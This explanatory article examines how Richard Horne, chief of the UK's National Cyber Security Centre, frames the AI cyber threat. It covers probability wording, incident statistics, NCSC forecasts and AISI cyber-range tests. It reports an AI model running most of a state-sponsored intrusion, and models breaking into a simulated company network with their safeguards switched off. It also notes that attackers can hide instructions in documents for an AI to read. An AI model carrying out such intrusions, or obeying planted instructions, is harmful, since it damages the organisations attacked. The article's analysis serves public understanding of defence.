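# Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, on AI and the cyber threat

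## Richard Horne, the NCSC and how it states the threat

Richard Horne has been chief executive of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) since October 2024. The NCSC is the UK's public authority on cyber security and part of GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency. In his speeches, Horne argues that artificial intelligence is dangerous chiefly because it lets attackers find and exploit weaknesses quickly and at scale, including those that organisations have tolerated for years.

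Horne came to the job from business. He earned a PhD in mathematics at Royal Holloway, University of London, and became managing director of cyber security at Barclays. In 2011 the bank seconded him to the Cabinet Office to help write the government's cyber security strategy. (Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Announces PwC’s Richard Horne as New CEO* calls it the first such strategy, though the Cabinet Office had published one in 2009.) He then moved to the professional services firm PwC UK, where he led the cyber security practice. According to Computer Weekly, he has also sat on the advisory boards of security start-ups, including Noetic Security and Cado.

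The NCSC announced Horne's appointment as chief executive on 19 April 2024 (Landi, 2024, *National Cyber Security Centre names Richard Horne as new chief executive*). He was to succeed Lindy Cameron, who was leaving to become High Commissioner to India, and Felicity Oswald ran the agency in the interim. The Record, a cyber security news site, noted that he would be the third permanent chief executive and the first with formal academic training in the subject. Both of his permanent predecessors had studied history at Oxford.

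### What the chief executive controls

The NCSC was set up in 2016 as the part of GCHQ that deals openly with companies, public bodies and individuals. It publishes technical advice, helps the victims of serious attacks and assesses the threat. Its analysts have access to secret intelligence because the agency is part of GCHQ. In *NCSC CEO’s speech to mark the launch of the NCSC Annual Review*, Horne (2024) cited that access as his basis for saying that hostile activity had grown in frequency, sophistication and intensity. Outsiders therefore have to take some of the agency's claims on trust.

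Horne also sits on the GCHQ board, according to ITPro's *NCSC appoints new CEO*. He directs the NCSC's staff and decides what the agency tells the public. He does not make law or set government policy, and because the NCSC is not a regulator, he cannot order a company to install an update. When attackers turned up the temperature in the refrigeration units of French supermarkets in October 2026, the NCSC could only warn the British organisations that had the same equipment and leave them to protect it. NCSC staff worked through the night to contact them, Horne told the Associated Press in ABC News' *UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure by 2028, official says* (2026).

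In his first major speech, in December 2024, Horne complained that the NCSC had been issuing guidance since its foundation and too few organisations had acted on it. As evidence that the guidance works, he cited research from insurers on Cyber Essentials, a government scheme of basic security controls. Organisations that had put the controls in place were 92% less likely to make a claim on their cyber insurance. That figure probably overstates the effect of the controls, since organisations that adopt them are likely to be careful in other ways too.

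The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is separate from the NCSC and is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. AISI tests what the most capable AI models can do, including attacks on computer networks. The NCSC is concerned with how real attackers use such models and how their targets should respond.

Horne makes most of his public statements at two annual events. He speaks at the launch of the NCSC's annual review (3 December in 2024, 14 October in 2025 and 3 November in 2026) and at CYBERUK, the government's cyber security conference, held in Glasgow in April 2026. He also gives occasional lectures, such as the one in June 2026 at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank. The annual review describes the threat and the agency's work, and is "not a vehicle for announcing government policy" (Jarnecki, 2025, *Joseph Jarnecki responds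 to the National Cyber Security Centre's annual review*).

### A flaw from discovery to late patching

Most of what Horne says about AI relies on a few technical terms, which a case from late October 2026 illustrates. Researchers working with AI found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that about 70% of the world's websites depend on. Each flaw is a *vulnerability*, a weakness that an attacker can use to get into a system. Code that uses a vulnerability is an *exploit*. ABC News reported that an exploit in this case could in theory let an outsider remotely control a web server without a password.

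Such a flaw is a *zero-day* as long as no fix exists. Even a conscientious website owner is exposed, because there is nothing to install. Once the developers release a fix, the flaw becomes a *known vulnerability*, and the people at risk are those who have not installed the fix.

Suppose that an online retailer puts the update off until January because it cannot afford to take its site down in the weeks before Christmas. Attackers can compare the old code with the corrected code and use the differences to write an exploit. They scan the internet for sites still running the old version, find the retailer's and install *ransomware*, malicious software that locks an organisation's files so that criminals can demand payment for releasing them. The attack relies entirely on what was already known in October. The NCSC's May 2025 assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, said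 that the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation had already shrunk to days, so a two-month delay is long.

Some systems never receive a fix. The French refrigeration controllers, for example, were *legacy technology*, old equipment that no longer received updates. Their owners had also connected them directly to the internet and left the default passwords in place. Horne said the attack did not involve AI.

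### The probability yardstick

The NCSC's analysts word their forecasts using a fixed list of phrases called the probability yardstick. It comes from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, the office that sets standards for analysts across the British government. Each phrase on the yardstick has a set range of probabilities, whereas in everyday English "likely" can mean anything from slightly better than even to nearly sure.

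| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | up to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95% and over |

The gaps between the ranges are deliberate, so that an analyst who is undecided between "likely" and "highly likely" has to choose one. The phrases indicate only how probable an event is, not how much harm it would do.

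In May 2025 the NCSC's analysts saw a "realistic possibility" of critical systems becoming more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027. On the probability yardstick they use, that phrase means 40–50%, so they thought this slightly more likely not to happen. Their judgement also applied only if defences lagged or stayed as they were. Someone who put the chance of that at 70%, and thought the danger negligible otherwise, would put the overall probability at about 0.7 × 0.45, or 32%, which is "unlikely" on the same yardstick.

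In June 2026 Horne passed on a stronger judgement, that by 2028 attackers will "likely" use AI to exploit known vulnerabilities in legacy technology at scale across critical national infrastructure, the systems behind essential services such as power, water and hospitals. "Likely" here means a probability of 55% to 75%. The judgement appears in RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*.

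The third judgement came with the annual review in November 2026. The journalist Alexander Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the NCSC now thought it "highly likely" that AI-powered malware would feature in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure by 2028. A single attack would be enough to fulfil this judgement, whereas the June judgement, rated "likely", was about attacks at scale across many systems. The November event should therefore be more probable, so the change to "highly likely" is not a sign that the agency had grown more alarmed since June.

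Headlines tend to leave out the probability. ABC News headlined its report of the November launch "UK will face AI cyberattacks". The article's text has "will likely", which on the yardstick would be a step below the judgement on ransomware. The NCSC's own press notice for the launch, *Cyber chief* (2026), also has no probability in its headline: "UK facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years".

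Replacing "highly likely" with "will" turns a probability of 80–90% into 100%, which changes what would count as a mistake. If the NCSC makes ten "highly likely" judgements and has its probabilities right, one or two should fail. A reader who has only seen "will" would take each failure as proof of a false alarm. A single outcome is also weak evidence for or against the forecast. The middle of the "highly likely" range is about 85%, and the middle of "likely" is about 65%. If the attack comes, the evidence favours the higher figure by 0.85 to 0.65, or only about 1.3 to 1. If it does not come, the evidence favours the lower figure by 0.35 to 0.15, or about 2.3 to 1, which is stronger but still far from a refutation.

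The yardstick governs the analysts' assessments, but speeches are worded more loosely. At the November launch, Horne also warned of the "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents over the coming months. "Real prospect" is not one of the yardstick's terms and has no percentage assigned to it.

### What the NCSC counts

The agency also publishes figures for past incidents. People and organisations report something suspicious, and NCSC staff decide which cases need their help and grade those cases by severity. The 2025 annual review covered September 2024 to August 2025. Infosecurity Magazine (2025) reported that the NCSC received 1,727 reports in that period and helped with 429 incidents, of which 204 were "nationally significant", meaning they fell in the top three grades of severity. There were 89 the year before, so the number rose by about 130%.

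The total caseload hardly moved, however. The NCSC had handled 430 incidents in the previous review year and 371 in the year before that, according to its *Risk facing UK "widely underestimated", cyber chief to warn*. The share that its staff graded as nationally significant rose from about a fifth to nearly a half. Attackers may have done more damage, or victims of serious attacks may have become more willing to call in the agency.

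The 50% rise reported in some coverage of the same review applies only to the 18 "highly significant" incidents in the second-highest grade (National Technology News, *‘Highly significant’ cyber-attacks rise by almost 50%, warns NCSC*).

At CYBERUK on 22 April 2026, Horne said that the NCSC was still handling about four nationally significant incidents a week. An annual total of 204 incidents works out to the same rate, and The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) noted that it had held fairly steady since October. Horne's new point in the speech, which Tabahriti (2026) covered for Reuters, was that most of the gravest incidents now came directly or indirectly from states, although criminal threats such as ransomware remained the most common risk for organisations.

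Horne gave a different count in his RUSI lecture of June 2026. He said the NCSC had managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical national infrastructure and its "supporting ecosystem" in the year to May 2026, and believed that about 75% of them were linked to states. The headline of Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026) is wrong about both the period and who was responsible. RUSI gives the period as a year, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber-Attacks on UK Critical Infrastructure, NCSC Warns* (2026) dates it from June 2025 to May 2026. The NCSC believed that roughly 150 of the incidents were linked to states, not 200.

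These 200 incidents cannot be added to the 204 from the annual review, or compared with them to show a trend. The 204 are incidents of a certain severity, whoever the victim was, while the 200 are incidents at a certain kind of victim, and Horne did not say how severe they were. The two periods also share three months, and some incidents may appear in both counts.

The annual review of November 2026 covers 1 September 2025 to 31 August 2026. Neither ABC News nor Martin gave the year's total of nationally significant incidents in reporting its launch. If the rate Horne described in April held through the summer, the total would be about 208, almost the same as the year before. This figure is an extrapolation and was not published by the NCSC.

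These counts don't show how many incidents involved AI, because they sort incidents by severity, victim or suspected origin rather than by the attacker's tools. On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks but gave no figure, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. A reliable figure would be hard to produce. Attackers now use AI agents, systems that carry out a series of actions with little human direction, and these create enough activity on a network for defenders to notice them. But an attacker who used a model beforehand, to find a flaw or write an exploit, may leave no evidence of it.

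## Horne's argument that AI exposes neglected technology

Horne's case does not depend on knowing how many attacks involve AI. He starts from the condition of the technology that organisations already run, and AI comes in as the reason why its flaws are about to cost them more. He gave the fullest version in November 2026, and it comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Old flaws are widespread, because organisations have spent decades buying technology cheaply and then neglecting it.
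2. Most of those flaws did little damage, because an attacker needed skill and time to find and use each one.
3. AI makes finding and using them quick and cheap.
4. Incidents will therefore multiply unless organisations replace outdated systems and get basic security right.

Horne's remark that the country had "got away with" its neglect makes little sense unless attackers' limited skill and time used to protect people, though he does not spell this out. Martin reports that he also insisted the danger had grown "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us". On Horne's account, familiar defences still work, but so many organisations lack them.

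### How AI entered the argument

Horne did not mention AI in his December 2024 speech. He warned that people were widely underestimating the risk to the country. He said the widening gap between the threat and the defences against it had struck him more than anything else since he took the job. His examples were the attacks on Synnovis, which runs laboratory tests for London hospitals, and on the British Library.

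Horne's recommendations, however, predate his argument about AI. He wanted organisations to follow the NCSC's guidance, treat security as an investment and prepare to recover when an attack gets through. He also wanted a market that rewarded "secure-by-design" technology, meaning products that are safe as sold, without the customer having to add protection. Because the advice came first, he plainly did not invent a problem to suit the fashion for AI, which counts in his favour. But he would probably have given much the same advice if AI had turned out to be useless to attackers, so the advice is not evidence of how dangerous AI is.

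At CYBERUK in Manchester in May 2025, Horne spoke of threats "manifesting on the streets, against our industries and our businesses". He called for a collective defence and said that offence was part of it, pointing to the National Cyber Force, a joint unit of GCHQ and the Ministry of Defence. *CYBERUK 2025 Cybersecurity Resilience* (2025), an account by ISC2, a professional body for security specialists, quotes nothing from the keynote about AI. AI was nevertheless one of the conference's themes, and the NCSC's analysts published their forecast on it that month.

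Attackers had already hit Marks & Spencer, the Co-op and Jaguar Land Rover when Horne first gave the rate of four incidents a week, at the launch of the annual review in October 2025. The government also used the launch to press company leaders to act, with Jarvis speaking as security minister (Jarvis, 2025, *Minister calls on business leaders to act now against cyber risks*).

AI became a leading theme of Horne's speech at CYBERUK in April 2026. *Government reinforces its message that there’s no excuse* (2026), a summary by the technology industry's trade association, techUK, lists the unknowns of an "AI-powered world" first among the speech's five themes. Horne described a "perfect storm" of advances in AI and international tension, according to Digital Watch's *UK’s National Cyber Security Centre chief warns of ‘perfect storm’*. He also repeated his old complaint that organisations had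 not dealt with the fundamentals, and said that frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, would expose where they had still not done so.

In his Glasgow speech, Horne added a reason to hurry. He warned that in a conflict, hacktivists (hackers with a political motive) could attack Britain at scale, and victims would not have the option of paying a ransom. A company locked out by ransomware can at least consider paying to regain access. If the attacker only wants to do damage, the company has to rebuild from its own backups, which requires the recovery planning that Horne had called "often overlooked" in 2024.

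The NCSC soon turned this argument into practical advice, telling organisations in *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (2026) to get ready for a flood of fixes addressing decades of *technical debt*, the work that piles up when people put off maintenance. The fixes help only organisations that can install them. Attackers can work backwards from a fix to the flaw, so an organisation that cannot keep up may be worse off than it was before anyone found the flaw.

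### A contest instead of a risk

In his RUSI lecture of June 2026, Horne argued that organisations should treat cyber security as a contest with an opponent rather than a risk to manage. The Record's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure* (2026) called this a notable departure from the NCSC's own vocabulary, since the agency's main framework for assessing security opens with an objective titled "managing security risk". Horne had already spoken of a "contest for cyberspace" in December 2024, but in 2026 he added the claim that thinking in terms of risk misleads organisations.

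A company that manages risk compares the cost of fixing a flaw with the expected loss from leaving it, and can often reasonably leave it. It may also check that it spends about as much on security as its competitors do, but Horne argued that the only useful comparison is with the attacker. AI makes attacks cheaper, which raises the expected loss even when nothing at the company has changed. Tolerating an old server may therefore be reckless now even if it was sound in 2023.

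Horne's answer to executives who ask when they will be done investing in security was "never". That is fair, but it doesn't help a company decide how much to spend this year, or whether to replace the payroll system before the warehouse scanners. Any organisation with a limited budget still has to manage risk by ranking its flaws by likelihood and harm. The lecture is more convincing as a warning against relying on old risk estimates than as an alternative to estimating risk.

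Horne also repeated his call for a "full court press", a basketball term for defending over the whole court. He warned in his keynote at the RSA Conference, a security industry event, that no single measure would be enough, according to The Record's *UK cyber chief urges ‘full court press’ to counter rising cyber threats*. He spent less of the RUSI lecture on AI than on hostile states. In that lecture he cited the NCSC's judgement on legacy technology, which is "likely" in RUSI's account but "highly likely" in The Record's.

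### "Tech on the cheap"

Horne (2026), in *Richard Horne's speech at the NCSC Annual Review 2026 launch*, opened with a woman running for a tube train, whose life turns out differently depending on whether she catches it. He said Britain was at a similar "sliding doors" moment. He warned that leaders might one day have to explain empty shelves and failed businesses, and why they had remained "willfully blind" (Claims Journal, *UK Cyber Chief Warns Firms 'Willfully Blind' to Hacking Risk*, 2026).

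Horne's speech mainly added an account of how the flaws had come about. Poireault (2026), in *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*, quotes his list of causes at length. Organisations keep systems running "for just one more year" after the maker has stopped supporting them, and put off upgrades to save money. They choose services on price without asking whether the supplier is secure. They give staff more access than they need for convenience, so an intruder with one stolen password can reach far into the network. They also do not pay for the monitoring that would reveal the intruder. Horne also blamed technology providers for failing to invest in security by design.

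There is good evidence of widespread neglect. Most successful attacks in the year to August 2026 used known flaws in internet-facing systems, stolen credentials or the deception of staff, according to Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*. Even state-linked groups often got in through flaws for which a fix was available. At large organisations, 88% of incidents began through a public-facing application, a remote access service, a deceptive message or misuse of a valid account. The last two don't require outdated technology, so "tech on the cheap" explains them only if the phrase also covers lax access and missing monitoring, as it does in Horne's list.

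There is also good evidence that AI has made flaws easier to find, though much of it comes from defenders. Horne pointed out that large technology companies now fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. The developers of Linux, the operating system that runs most web servers, had fixed more than a thousand in its core in one month.

When he spoke, there was less evidence that attackers were exploiting flaws on a similar scale. Martin reports that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation, and the NCSC did not announce its "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks until three weeks later. The incident counts do not show whether exploitation had risen. Constantin gives 80 nationally significant incidents for the review year, whereas Horne's April rate of four a week implied about 208. That rate would have produced more than 130 by the day he spoke in April, so the NCSC must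 have changed its grading or used the two figures for different things. In any case, the "unprecedented rise" was a forecast.

The refrigeration attacks, which spread to supermarkets from Sweden to Belgium on the day before the speech, show how much damage neglect can do by itself, but they are not evidence for the other half of Horne's argument, that AI makes the damage worse. According to NCSC officials, the attackers probably did not need advanced AI, as with the French attack in October. Horne called the attacks "just the foothills" in The Straits Times' *Supermarket fridge attack is just the start, says UK cybersecurity chief* (2026), a Reuters report. They do suggest what an attacker could do with a tool that found neglected equipment automatically.

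### What renewal can and cannot fix

In early December 2026, Horne told the BBC that the leader of any large organisation without a technology renewal programme reporting to the board should have one "by Monday lunch" (Ingham, 2026, *NCSC head warns AI is exposing years of underinvestment in technology*). A board could set up a programme that quickly, but replacing old systems takes years. Horne said that organisations had piled technology upon technology without keeping it current, which left them with systems that were both complex and vulnerable.

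The phrase "old flaws" covers both known vulnerabilities and zero-days. Renewal works well against known vulnerabilities because it replaces equipment that can no longer receive fixes. Against zero-days like the two in PHP, it helps only by ensuring that the owner can install a fix the day it appears. Until then, the owner must rely on limited access, monitoring and backups. Ingham's report of the interview refers to hackers using AI to find previously unknown flaws, which Horne's remedy does less to address.

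In *Why ‘building strong foundations’ has never mattered more* (2026), a chapter of its annual review, the NCSC called the fundamentals the best way to repel "many of the commodity attacks" of today, meaning attacks that use widely available tools. It did not promise that these measures would stop a capable state.

The scale of the task is another difficulty. As an invented example, if British networks contained 100,000 usable weaknesses, each with a 0.1% chance of leading to an incident in a given year, there would be 100 incidents a year. If AI raised that chance to 1%, there would be 1,000, and organisations would have to remove 90% of the weaknesses to get back to 100. Whatever the starting figures, a tenfold rise in the chance of an incident cancels out a tenfold cut in the number of weaknesses. Renewal is still worth doing under these assumptions, because each weakness removed prevents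 ten times as many incidents as before, but it may not be enough to bring the total down.

### Boards or suppliers

Horne addresses boards because they control the money. A security manager can report that a system is out of date, but only the directors can decide to spend millions on replacing it. They can also act without waiting for Parliament. This is the best argument for his approach, especially for equipment that is already installed, which no future law on product design will fix.

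The government has mostly backed it with encouragement. More than 230 businesses have signed a Cyber Resilience Pledge, Poireault reports, and small and medium-sized firms can get 75% off Cyber Essentials certification, which lowers the price to between £80 and £125 plus VAT.

Encouraging organisations to improve their security has not worked well, as Horne's 2024 complaint about unused guidance suggests. Jarnecki, commenting on the 2025 review, granted that the NCSC was doing what it could within a limited mandate, but thought the attacks on British retailers and carmakers showed that "business as usual is not enough". A commentator on the Glasgow speech told IT Security Guru (2026) that most organisations were still struggling to put basic controls in place, and that tight budgets forced security chiefs to do more with less. Skills may be even scarcer than money. ISC2 cites a government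 finding that 44% of UK organisations lack the skills for the basic tasks in Cyber Essentials, so a board that accepts Horne's argument may have nobody to carry it out.

Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, has focused on suppliers. Martin quotes him as writing in 2025 that the industry already knows how to build secure products, but that the commercial incentives to do so "are not sufficient". In a hypothetical case, a software company could spend £1 million removing a class of flaws before it releases a product. If it doesn't, 10,000 customers will each lose £500 on average, or £5 million in all. The country would be better off if the company spent the money, but the company saves £1 million by leaving the flaws in, and customers can't punish it because they can't see the difference when they buy.

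Liability would change that calculation by moving some of the £5 million back to the supplier. The government said in its autumn 2026 budget that it would consult on whether to hold technology companies liable for breaches that insecure products cause. Cheap AI tools for finding flaws strengthen the case for liability, because a supplier can less easily claim that nobody could have found the flaw before release.

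There are serious objections to liability too. If a supplier issues a fix in October and a retailer ignores it until January, a court has to divide the blame between them. Volunteers write much of the software everyone relies on, including large parts of Linux and PHP, and they have no revenue to pay damages with. Suppliers might also respond by ending support for old products sooner, which would leave more legacy technology in use.

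The customers Horne addresses have the same incentive problem. Jaguar Land Rover reported direct costs of about £196 million from the 2025 cyberattack on the company, according to Constantin, and the NCSC said the attack helped to hold UK growth to 0.1% in the third quarter of that year. A carmaker's directors have good reason to avoid the direct costs but much less reason to spend money on protecting the rest of the economy. Regulation can give them more reason to do so.

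Horne has accepted that argument in part. In December 2024 he welcomed the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would compel operators of essential services to make improvements, and called such laws "crucial steps". He has also criticised suppliers, complaining on a podcast reported by ThreatBeat of attacks through zero-days that "frankly shouldn't be there" and calling code quality a big issue. But neither Martin nor Poireault reports him endorsing liability, even though he gave the November speech within days of the announcement. He has said that the market should reward secure products, but has not said how the law should bring that about.

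Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, had suggested that people might keep more than one bank account in case of disruption. Horne told the BBC that he did not have a second bank himself. He said he had a lot of confidence in Britain's financial services because he had worked in the industry and knew how much attention it gave to security. Banks are also among the most closely regulated companies in the country, so boards in the sector he trusts do not act on encouragement alone.

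### Testing AI models before release

A government could also act on the AI models rather than the technology they expose. Blaise Metreweli, the chief of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, said in early December that her officers were monitoring "potentially catastrophic risks" from AI. Ingham reports that she called for independent tests of AI models before their public release.

Part of the case for this is that only a handful of companies develop the most capable models, while the flaws are spread over millions of systems whose owners have ignored advice for years. A test before release can show how well a model finds and exploits flaws while its developer can still hold it back. A delay would be useful even if the developer eventually released the model, because software makers could use the model in the meantime to find and fix flaws in their own products. It would do little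 for equipment like the supermarket refrigerators, whose owners never install fixes.

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, opposes making such tests a legal requirement. He argued that Britain could not slow AI development through legislation, and that it risked losing access to the most advanced technology if it imposed restrictions alone. This is a strong objection for cyber security, because a British law would not stop a criminal abroad from using a model released elsewhere, and British companies might have to defend themselves with weaker tools than their attackers had. Its strength depends on whether developers would leave the British market to avoid a test or accept it as they do other rules.

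Metreweli and Reynolds may disagree less than they appear to, since independent testing does not have to be a legal duty. AISI already tests frontier models. Their disagreement matters when a developer refuses a test or releases a model after a bad result, because the government would then need a law to stop the developer.

Ingham reports no view from Horne on whether such a law is needed. Horne's argument is compatible with one, even though he blames neglected technology and denies that AI has invented new attacks. On his premises, incidents have risen because flaws were neglected and because AI has made them easier to find, so reducing either cause would help. His preference for renewal fits his job of advising the owners of computer systems.

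## What the NCSC forecast about AI, and what happened

Horne's claim that AI makes flaws quick and cheap to exploit is partly a forecast, and the NCSC's analysts were making forecasts about AI before he arrived. They have published three assessments of AI and cyber attacks. In all three, they expect AI to make familiar methods faster and more effective, but the assessments differ on which part of an attack it will help most.

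| | January 2024 | May 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Two years | To 2027 | To 2028 |
| Main use of AI | Deceiving people, for example with convincing emails | Finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits | Raising speed and scale generally, with AI-powered malware "highly likely" in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure |
| Vulnerability discovery | Limited help, mostly for attackers who are already capable | "Highly likely" to be the most significant development | Attackers could exploit flaws before organisations install fixes |
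| Automation | Exploits and movement through a network still need human expertise | Fully automated advanced attacks "unlikely" | Routine use of AI by China and Russia "highly likely"; no judgement on full automation reported |
| Stated assumptions | No significant breakthrough in transformative AI | For the judgement on critical systems, that defences lag or stay as they are | None reported |

The third assessment, the NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, came out in the same month as the 2026 annual review. The judgements in the last column come from the review.

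### January 2024: better deception, few new exploits

The NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* rated how much AI would help three classes of attacker at each stage of an attack. It gave the highest rating, "significant uplift", to novices using *social engineering*, which means tricking people into handing over a password or opening a malicious file. A language model could write the messages without the spelling and translation mistakes that often give them away. For malware and exploits, the paper forecast "minimal uplift" for organised criminals and only a "realistic possibility" of uplift for the most capable states.

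In 2024 the NCSC's analysts were cautious about exploits because they expected good training data to be scarce. They thought AI could produce malware that evaded security filters only if it was trained on high-quality examples, and that perhaps a few states had enough of them. That reasoning now looks weak. Martin reports that by November 2026 the NCSC was attributing the low cost of AI-assisted attacks partly to "cheap, capable open models", which attackers can use without a private stock of exploits. The analysts had, however, allowed a "realistic possibility" that data and expertise would matter less as better models spread.

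The forecast was more accurate, at least at first. The analysts thought the more advanced uses of AI were "unlikely" before 2025, and AISI found that no model could complete its expert-level hacking tasks before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

Before the two years were up, Anthropic had also described a campaign against roughly 30 organisations by a group it judged to be Chinese state-sponsored. Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, reported in *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* that an AI model ran most of the intrusion. The NCSC had been right that capable states were best placed to use AI in advanced operations. But it had expected AI to give even those states "minimal uplift" in moving through a network after the break-in, which is hard to reconcile with a model running most of the intrusion.

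The NCSC assumed no breakthrough in transformative AI, but this would be a weak defence of its forecast. Its glossary gives artificial general intelligence as the example of such a breakthrough, and the models of 2025 fell short of that. They improved on existing models, and a two-year forecast has to allow for ordinary improvement.

### May 2025: the digital divide

Fifteen months later the NCSC moved vulnerability research and exploit development to the top of the list. It thought AI would almost certainly help attackers use known vulnerabilities against unpatched systems, and was highly likely to help skilled groups find zero-days. The 2025 assessment also covered attacks on AI systems themselves, which the 2024 assessment had left out. It warned that an organisation which connects AI to its data and machinery gives attackers another way in, since they might, for instance, hide instructions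 in a document the AI will read. Woollacott (2026) reports in *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* that the 2026 annual review extends this warning to hospitals, airports and power stations.

The NCSC's best-known judgement of May 2025 was that there would "almost certainly" be a digital divide between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large proportion that are more vulnerable. The NCSC derived this from another judgement, that there was only a "remote chance" of everyone having AI for cyber defence by 2027. On the yardstick, "remote chance" means a probability of up to 5%, so the probability that some would have it and others would not was at least 95%.

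The arithmetic is fine, but the forecast is very hard to get wrong because organisations always differ in how well they defend themselves. The claim that "a large proportion" will be on the vulnerable side could turn out false, but the NCSC put no figure on it. A proper test would measure how many organisations install an urgent fix within, say, a day, and whether attackers break into the rest more often.

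The judgement that AI tools would "highly likely" give more attackers access to intrusion capability is easier to check, and it has held up. AISI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, on 70 narrow hacking tasks and found that it did about as well as the best models released four months earlier. A group without a state's budget can therefore expect to have the capability of the best models fairly soon after their release.

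### November 2026: what would count as coming true

In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of its annual review, the NCSC judged that AI was "unlikely to fundamentally change the goals of hostile actors" but highly likely to make those actors faster and more efficient. The IT Nerd's *UK warns AI-powered ransomware will likely target critical infrastructure by 2028* (2026) adds the warning that attackers could use AI to find flaws before organisations deploy the fixes. According to The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026), Horne said in his launch speech that China "highly likely has the intent" to use AI against British critical infrastructure and is the best placed to do it. This judgement about China's intent could be correct even if no attack came.

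The two main forecasts for 2028 will be hard to score. "AI-powered malware" might mean malware that an AI model helped to write, or malware that relies on a model while it runs. In the first case, the forecast could come true without anyone noticing, because investigators often cannot tell how a criminal wrote a program. The public also can't check the forecast that China and Russia will "routinely" use AI, though the NCSC may be able to from secret intelligence. "By 2028" could mean before the year starts or before it ends, but the agency's headline of "within two years" suggests the later date.

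### Two statements in November

Officials said on 3 November 2026 that software makers were finding many more vulnerabilities, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. On 24 November the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The two statements look inconsistent, because the period since September includes 3 November.

They can both be true. The officials were comparing exploitation with a surge in discoveries, and exploitation could rise without keeping up. The attacks reported on 24 November also did not depend on those discoveries. In the post that Martin covered, the NCSC wrote, "None of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and its examples of what AI finds quickly were an organisation's own lapses, such as a forgotten key. Attackers may also have used AI for break-ins they would have attempted anyway. For example,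 AI-assisted attacks could rise from 5 to 30 a month while the total stayed at 100, with no increase in exploitation.

The NCSC has not explained why Horne was still presenting a rise in incidents as a prospect for the coming months on 3 November, when its staff had presumably already seen some of these attacks. One possible reason is that he was launching a review whose data stopped at the end of August, while an incident handler and a data scientist co-wrote the later post and could draw on current cases.

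The "marked rise" fits the 2025 forecast that AI would increase the volume of attacks by improving existing techniques. It supports Horne's "unprecedented rise" less strongly, because the NCSC gave no numbers. AI agents are easy to notice on a network, so the agency's sample will overrepresent clumsy attackers relative to quiet ones. The same bias affects its reassurance that best practice can prevent "nearly everything the NCSC has seen".

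### The Zero Energy test

A week later AISI published results that were more about what AI could do than about how attackers were using it. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete The Last Ones, a *cyber range* (a simulated network for testing attacks) that represented a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models had completed the hardest of them.

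Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional firm that produces sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the NCSC reviewed the design. The range follows many recommended defensive practices. In its earlier ranges, AISI had planted a weak path for the models to find, but it planted none in this one.

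| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An infrastructure problem cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both models cost between $10 and $11 an hour at the median, so the newer one was cheaper because it finished sooner. The models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen before in its ranges. Like the NCSC, AISI evidently found this progress hard to forecast. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

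The jump from never succeeding to succeeding every time probably exaggerates how much the models improved, because breaking into a whole network takes a chain of steps and one failure can end the attempt. If the chain has ten steps, a model that manages each step 60% of the time will complete the chain in fewer than 1% of attempts. At 95% per step, it will complete the chain in about 60% of attempts, and at 99%, in about 90%.

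Tests on real software and hardware show a more gradual change. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on tasks without planted flaws. The success rate rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on the easy challenges, and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top "Elite" category.

### How far the result carries

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so a member of the public using GPT-6.2 Astra would not get the same help. No security team was watching the network or responding. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, AISI acknowledged that a misconfiguration had given the models more internal access at the start than intended, though they had no login credentials. The test network was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. All twelve runs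 were against this same network, so they show that GPT-6.2 Astra beats it reliably but not how many others it would beat.

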